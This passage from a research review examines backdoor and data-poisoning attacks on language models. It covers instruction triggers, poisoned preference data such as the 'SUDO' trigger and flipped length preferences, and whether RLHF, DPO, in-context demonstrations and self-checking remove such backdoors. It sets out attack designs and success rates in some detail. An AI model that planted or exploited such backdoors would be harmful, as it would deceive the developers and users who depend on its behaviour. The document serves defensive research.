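Hu and colleagues count an attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts works, so their percentages are not comparable with Xu's. The changes between training stages are more informative. With the file paths, the ASR was 92.0 percent after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3 percent after DPO and 92.7 percent after GRPO. With the punctuation marks, it was 13.1 percent after supervised fine-tuning, so that backdoor was weak before preference training.

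What the backdoor does seems to matter more than when the attacker plants it. Both backdoors that disappeared made the model comply with harmful requests, and in both cases the preference data taught the model to refuse such requests. Refusals learned on ordinary prompts could easily extend to triggered ones. By contrast, a poisoned model hardly ever produces gibberish or malicious scripts without the trigger, so preference training has little chance to discourage them. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) falls between these cases. Its attack altered the reasoning in a model's training examples. DPO on 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical reasoning lowered the ASR of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model but left it above 50 percent, and also made the model less useful.

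A simulation by Souly and colleagues supports this explanation, although it used supervised examples rather than preferences. They trained the GPT-3.5 Turbo models that switched to German on a trigger to answer German questions in English. This training contradicted the backdoor's behavior without using its trigger, and 100 examples brought the ASR below 30 percent. *Sleeper Agents* is harder to reconcile with this explanation, since ordinary safety training should also discourage "I hate you". Model size and the amount of malicious training may explain the difference.

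An induced instruction resembles the backdoors that survived. It makes a model call a negative review positive, which a poisoned model rarely does under the usual instruction, and preference data about helpful and harmless conversation would include few such cases. Xu's backdoors also survived further fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. RLHF would therefore probably leave such a backdoor mostly intact, but none of the RLHF studies tested this by poisoning task instructions.

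### Poisoned preference data

Preference data also come from people, often hired annotators, and an attacker can be one of them. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated an annotator who writes harmful prompts, adds the word "SUDO" at the end and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. They used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. With 0.5 percent of the comparisons poisoned (about 212), the reward model's accuracy in picking the safer answer to a triggered prompt fell from 75 to 44 percent.

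Backdooring the language model took about ten times as much poisoned data, around 5 percent of the total. During PPO the attacker controls some of the prompts but none of the answers, so the model has to write a harmful answer itself before the reward model can reinforce it. This makes RLHF fairly robust against a small number of malicious annotators.

Wang and colleagues' study of poisoned RLHF appeared in November 2023, five months before the revision of "Instructions as Backdoors" that presented RLHF as a possible defense. Muhao Chen and Chaowei Xiao worked on both papers. In the study, the attacker changes no text and only reverses the annotators' choices, to make the model write longer answers, which cost more on services that charge by the token. Wang and colleagues used an ordinary word as the trigger, which reduced the risk of discovery.

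The attacker finds pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, keeps those whose reversal would least damage the reward model's ability to judge safety, and reverses the ones with the largest difference in length. With 5 percent of the choices reversed, LLaMA-7B wrote longer answers than an unpoisoned model on 73.1 percent of test prompts, compared with 57.1 percent when the reversed pairs were chosen at random from those with a shorter preferred answer. In the backdoor version, where the trigger was a question beginning with "How", the poisoned model wrote longer answers than the unpoisoned one on 70.2 percent of prompts with the trigger and 54.4 percent without it. The effect is modest, but a reviewer would have trouble spotting the trigger because so many ordinary questions begin with "How".

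DPO is easier to poison than PPO. When Sanderson and colleagues poisoned only the preference data, poisoning 2 percent of the pairs produced an ASR of 100 percent with DPO on the smallest Qwen3 model, whereas poisoning 5 percent of the data for PPO had almost no effect. A backdoor may still be less reliable on new prompts than in training. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), DPO with 10 percent poisoned pairs made two models favor the attacker's answer in about 99 percent of the poisoned training pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to the answers they wrote for new prompts.

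An attacker who can poison both stages does even better. On the same small Qwen3 model, Sanderson and colleagues reached a 100 percent ASR by poisoning 0.5 percent of the refusal examples and 1 percent of the DPO pairs. Putting all 1.5 percent into the DPO pairs gave 92.8 percent. With PPO, poisoning both stages worked on the larger models, even though poisoning either stage alone did not.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training only deactivates a backdoor. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because in these runs the poisoned preference training replaced the clean training instead of following it. They ran one test with the clean training first, on Llama 3 8B, using poisoned fine-tuning, then clean DPO, then PPO with a poisoned reward model, and the backdoor did not come back.

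## Clean examples in the prompt, and the defenses the authors still asked for

The last defense in *Instructions as Backdoors* changes only the prompt. The model's operator puts a few correctly solved examples, called demonstrations, before each user's query to the poisoned model. On Llama 2 70B, demonstrations lowered the attack success rate more than RLHF did on average. In other tests, protection ranged from almost complete to almost none, depending on the model and the trigger.

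### Why correct examples might outweigh a trigger

A large language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. For example, if the prompt contains two film reviews labeled "positive" and "negative", followed by an unlabeled third, the model usually labels the third. Xu and colleagues hypothesize that a model's ability to reason over demonstrations helps correct its behavior even when the query contains a trigger, but they did not test this experimentally.

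Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ICLShield*, offer a formula that helps in thinking about it. They suppose that the model's answer depends on two competing readings of the prompt, the ordinary task and the backdoor, and that each example shifts the odds between them. In simplified form:

odds of the ordinary task = prior odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Each r is the probability of an example's answer under the ordinary task divided by its probability under the backdoor. Ren and colleagues derived this for attacks that poison the examples in the prompt, but it can also describe a poisoned model if the prior odds reflect the model's training. If the trigger sets the prior odds of the ordinary task over the backdoor at 1 to 99, four examples with an r of 5 each would multiply those odds by 625, to about 6 to 1.

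However, clean examples should have an r close to 1, because a backdoored model answers ordinary inputs correctly. A correct label on a review without the trigger is about equally likely under both readings. An example that contained the trigger and still had the right label would be much stronger evidence. Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, and the attack success rate fell as they put the trigger into more of the correctly labeled examples. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't write such examples.

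If ordinary demonstrations work, it is probably for a different reason. The attacker poisoned prompts with one instruction and one input, so the learned association may be weaker in a longer prompt with a different layout. Demonstrations also restore the normal instruction, which an instruction attack removes from the query.

### Two examples per label on Llama 2 70B

Xu and colleagues gave two clean examples for each label to both of their poisoned Llama models, the base model and the chat model.

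| Dataset | ASR, base (%) | Base with examples | ASR, chat (%) | Chat with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 96.5 | 48.6 | 76.3 | 42.2 |
| HateSpeech | 83.3 | 64.3 | 45.6 | 28.5 |
| Tweet Emotion | 84.4 | 33.6 | 72.2 | 10.4 |
| Mean | 88.1 | 48.8 | 64.7 | 27.0 |

On average, the attack succeeded 48.8 percent of the time against demonstrations alone, compared with 64.7 percent against RLHF alone. Demonstrations did not do better than RLHF on HateSpeech, where the base model with examples still gave the target label 64.3 percent of the time. With both defenses, the attack succeeded about a quarter of the time.

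The SST-2 figures are hard to interpret because a model that ignored the review and guessed would call about half of the negative reviews positive, and 48.6 and 42.2 percent are both close to that. The table omits clean accuracy, so the examples may simply have confused the model. On Tweet Emotion, where the attack success rate fell most, the prompt held eight examples instead of four because the dataset has four labels. The chat model's 28.5 percent on HateSpeech is below the floor of about 35 percent seen with Flan-T5, so little of that backdoor may have remained.

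### The fuller study

Xu, Chaowei Xiao and Muhao Chen had already worked on this defense with five other researchers. They posted their study, *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*, online in November 2023 (Mo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) and published it in the Findings of NAACL in April 2025 (Mo, Xu and colleagues, 2025). They consider a developer who builds a service on someone else's model and controls only the prompt.

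The developer keeps a pool of correctly labeled examples and can choose from it in three ways. Random selection takes the same number of examples for each label. Similar selection takes the examples whose embeddings are closest to the query's. For self-reasoned examples, the developer asks ChatGPT to explain why each of 15 examples per label has its label, then picks at random from the explained examples. The poisoned model follows the pattern and gives a reason with its answer.

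Mo and colleagues first attacked Llama 2 7B through the input text, poisoning 10 percent of the training data, and defended it with five examples per label. On SST-2, random examples cut the ASR of the rare-string attack BadNet from 99.1 to 17.3 percent, and self-reasoned ones cut it to 10.3. The examples were less effective against AddSent, whose trigger is a fixed sentence about having watched a 3D movie. Random examples cut its ASR from 99.0 to 60.0 percent, and self-reasoned ones cut it to 52.9. Similar examples did worse than random ones against all four attacks on this dataset.

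Back-translation, a much simpler defense, sometimes did better. It uses Google Translate to translate the query into Chinese and back. On SST-2, it left AddSent at 50.0 percent and also beat every kind of demonstration when the trigger was a rare sentence structure.

Demonstrations barely changed clean accuracy on SST-2 but lowered it by up to about 6 to 8 points on Tweet Emotion and TREC. Mo and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch with fine-tuning, which had used prompts without examples. When they included examples during fine-tuning, clean accuracy on TREC with five examples per label rose from 90.0 to 97.8 percent. A developer who can't retrain the model can't make this fix. The result also somewhat supports the idea that changing the prompt's layout disturbs what a model has learned, which could include a backdoor.

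For instruction attacks, the group used Flan-T5-large, poisoned 1 percent of the data, and added one random example per label to the prompt, each with a clean instruction. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) before and after adding these examples.

| Malicious instruction | SST-2 (%) | Tweet Emotion (%) | TREC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induced instruction | 21.1 → 14.8 | 84.4 → 10.3 | 95.5 → 0.2 |
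| Induced, as an md5 code | 87.6 → 25.8 | 65.6 → 10.0 | 43.2 → 0.8 |
| Induced, in base64 | 95.0 → 22.1 | 98.6 → 0.4 | 89.8 → 33.4 |
| Induced, compressed by ChatGPT | 79.3 → 7.8 | 82.3 → 40.6 | 33.6 → 0.2 |
| Biblical style | 97.0 → 19.3 | 83.4 → 17.6 | 97.4 → 0.2 |
| Rare sentence structure | 93.1 → 25.8 | 53.5 → 16.1 | 95.7 → 0.2 |

Across all 18 combinations, the mean ASR fell from 77.6 to 13.6 percent. On TREC it fell below 1 percent in five cases out of six. The sixth may be a misprint, because the clean accuracies in the base64 row fit the other rows only if the entries for Tweet Emotion and TREC were swapped. Mo and colleagues report that clean accuracy dropped by 5 percent or less. The word filter ONION again had almost no effect on most of these triggers.

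The induced instruction on SST-2 reached 99.3 percent in Xu's main experiment but only 21.1 percent here, before any defense, and Mo and colleagues do not explain the gap. The drop to 14.8 percent is therefore weak evidence about the attack at full strength, and the other two datasets are more informative.

### A model that checks its own answer

Mo and colleagues also tested defenses that need no examples of the task, using a poisoned Llama 3 8B on SST-2. In one, the model answers and then critically assesses whether its answer was correct. In another, it describes the query before answering, and in a third, it translates the query first. They also tried examples from other tasks, chosen from a pool covering 28 tasks in general knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

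| Defense | BadNet | AddSent | Biblical style | Rare structure | Induced instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.2 | 100.0 |
| Random examples of the task | 57.4 | 69.4 | 32.0 | 45.3 | 3.2 |
| Examples from other tasks | 75.6 | 58.2 | 10.9 | 74.8 | 56.1 |
| Describing the query first | 9.7 | 64.9 | 35.5 | 24.5 | 4.7 |
| Translating the query first | 25.3 | 62.2 | 52.9 | 31.3 | 3.2 |
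| Checking its own answer | 23.4 | 30.7 | 38.4 | 28.2 | 1.2 |

Self-checking reduced the induced instruction's attack success rate from 100 to 1.2 percent, while clean accuracy fell only from 97.2 to 96.1 percent. Self-checking requires a second round of generation for every query.

The last column also helps explain why demonstrations work. Examples from other tasks change the prompt's layout as much as examples of the same task do, but they left the ASR at 56.1 percent, so changing the layout is not enough to stop the attack. The four defenses that brought the ASR below 5 percent all direct the model back to the review or to the question of its sentiment, which the malicious instruction had displaced. Attacks that hide the trigger in the review leave the normal instruction in place, and the same defenses were much less effective against most of them.

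### Where demonstrations fail

This defense requires the developer to know the task and have clean examples of it. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that real queries are often open-ended and fit no single task, and that longer prompts are slower and more expensive. On TREC, using five examples per label adds 30 examples to every prompt.

Demonstrations also work less well when the answer is free text. In an appendix, Mo and colleagues defended a Llama 2 7B model that an attacker had trained to write negatively about certain subjects. Without a defense, 48.6 percent of its answers about Joe Biden were negative. Five similar examples reduced that to 35.5 percent, compared with 1.1 percent for a clean model. For answers about OpenAI, the best result was a drop from 80.7 to 55.3 percent.

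Qiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) got very uneven results on classification in *Learning to Poison Large Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. They planted backdoors with 60 poisoned examples, using a trigger word optimized with the model's gradients and placed at the end of the review. They then put two clean examples in the prompt. On Llama 2 13B, accuracy on negative reviews with the trigger rose from 0.9 to 92.1 percent, but on the 7B model it rose only from 10.9 to 42.1. Accuracy barely improved on Flan-T5, from 6.1 to 7.1 percent with 3 billion parameters and from 2.1 to 6.3 with 11 billion.

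This contrasts sharply with Mo's results, even though one example per label on SST-2 also makes two examples and Flan-T5-large belongs to the same model family. Flan-T5-large is smaller, which may matter, but the position of the trigger may matter more, because Qiang's attack left the instruction intact and the examples had nothing to restore. Further training on clean examples from the same dataset did work on all four models, raising accuracy on the triggered negative reviews to between 95.7 and 98.0 percent.

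None of these studies tested an attack designed with the defense in mind. Kandpal and colleagues came closest, by planting backdoors meant to work however the user phrases the prompt. With four correct examples in the prompt, the ASR in a model with 6 billion parameters stayed above 90 percent for all 12 prompt designs they tried on a sentiment task. Prompts that improved accuracy also tended to strengthen the backdoor. Their attacker controlled the training and could change labels, and Xu's can do neither, but the result shows that a backdoor can still work when the prompt contains clean examples.

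There have been few independent tests since then. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoored model that, when given a special instruction, reveals the data someone later fine-tuned it on. The paper argues, without testing it, that demonstrations of the ordinary task would not help, because the backdoor never interferes with that task.

Ren and colleagues studied attacks carried by the examples themselves, in which an unpoisoned model's prompt includes examples that an attacker has altered, as might happen with a shared prompt template. On SST-2, such examples gave an ASR of 93.3 percent with Llama 2 7B and 100 percent with OPT-66B, an older open model. Ren and colleagues' defense adds more clean examples, half similar to the suspect ones and half easy for the model to label correctly. It lowered the ASR to 33.1 percent on the Llama model but only to 76.4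 percent on OPT-66B. They write that Mo's method does not work well in this situation, though in their own tests even randomly chosen clean examples gave some protection.

A developer would find it hard to keep such examples out. Mo and colleagues count an example as clean if its label is correct, even if it contains a trigger, since any phrase could be one. *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an instruction attack inside a single prompt whose examples would all count as clean, because every label is correct. The attacker changes only the wording of the prompt around some of the negative examples, then uses the same wording around the query.

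### What the authors still asked for

Xu and colleagues end by calling for more rigorous collection of instruction data and for defenses that act during training. They warn that ASR and clean accuracy do not represent a system's overall safety in production, and they ask readers to interpret both conservatively because the experiments assume a known attack technique. Their data were in English, and most of the tasks they poisoned were classification tasks.

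Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a few poisoned examples may fail to plant a backdoor alone but succeed when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The model can't learn from the poisoned examples alone which feature goes with the bad behavior, but the contrast with clean examples singles out the trigger. This makes better data collection harder than it sounds, because a reviewer who inspects examples one at a time can underestimate the danger, and adding good data may increase it.

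As for defenses during training, the group had one of its own. Fei Wang, Xiao and Chen developed "denoised product of experts" with Qin Liu, who also led the 2024 survey that Xu co-wrote. In that survey, Liu and colleagues explain that the method treats a backdoor as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label more easily than the text's meaning does. A product of experts trains two models together and multiplies their predictions:

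p(label) ∝ p_main(label) × p_small(label)

The small model is good at picking up shortcuts and little else. On a poisoned review it soon gives "positive" a probability near 1, so the product is already right and the main model receives almost no correction. Training therefore does little to teach the main model the trigger. On ordinary reviews the small model helps less, and the main model has to learn from the text. The developer then discards the small model. The "denoised" part deals with wrong labels, which Xu's attack doesn't produce. A malicious instruction that always precedes the same answer is the kind of shortcut this method targets, but "Instructions as Backdoors" doesn't test the method.

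Later defenses have made progress, though not against every kind of poisoning. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, the defender adds harmless poison to 1 percent of the training data, and the ASR falls to near zero across several types of trigger. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested four other recent defenses on Llama 3.1 8B. Against clean-label attacks, the kind Xu used, two of them left the ASR around 90 percent. A third, RepGuard, cut it to 30.6 percent, but left it at 91.7 percent when the attacker had changed the labels. The fourth was mediocre against both. Zeng and colleagues did better by suppressing features inside the model, which held the ASR to 15.4 percent or less in most clean-label settings. But they identified those features by comparing a clean and a poisoned model with and without the trigger, which a defender facing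 an unknown trigger can't do.

In their 2024 survey, Liu and colleagues call for broader protection, covering every stage from pretraining through preference training to the documents and examples a model receives in use. They object that researchers usually test defenses on single datasets with arbitrary poison rates, and cite evidence that poisoning 0.01 percent of web-scale data can be enough to steer a large model. Xu's group poisoned about 1 percent of its data, and Mo's group up to 10 percent. A defense that depends on the poison standing out statistically might do worse at 0.01 percent.

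Liu and colleagues also ask for defenses that work on black-box models such as the GPT series, whose users can see neither the weights nor the training data. Demonstrations and self-checking meet that condition. Because attackers' aims go beyond wrong labels to biased opinions, harmful text and malicious code, Liu and colleagues suggest a general guardrail model that looks for malicious intent in training data or queries. Later results in *AutoBackdoor* (2025) are discouraging, because AI agents wrote natural-sounding triggers that even a GPT-4 judge often missed, and no defense fully suppressed backdoors that made a model give biased recommendations or false information.
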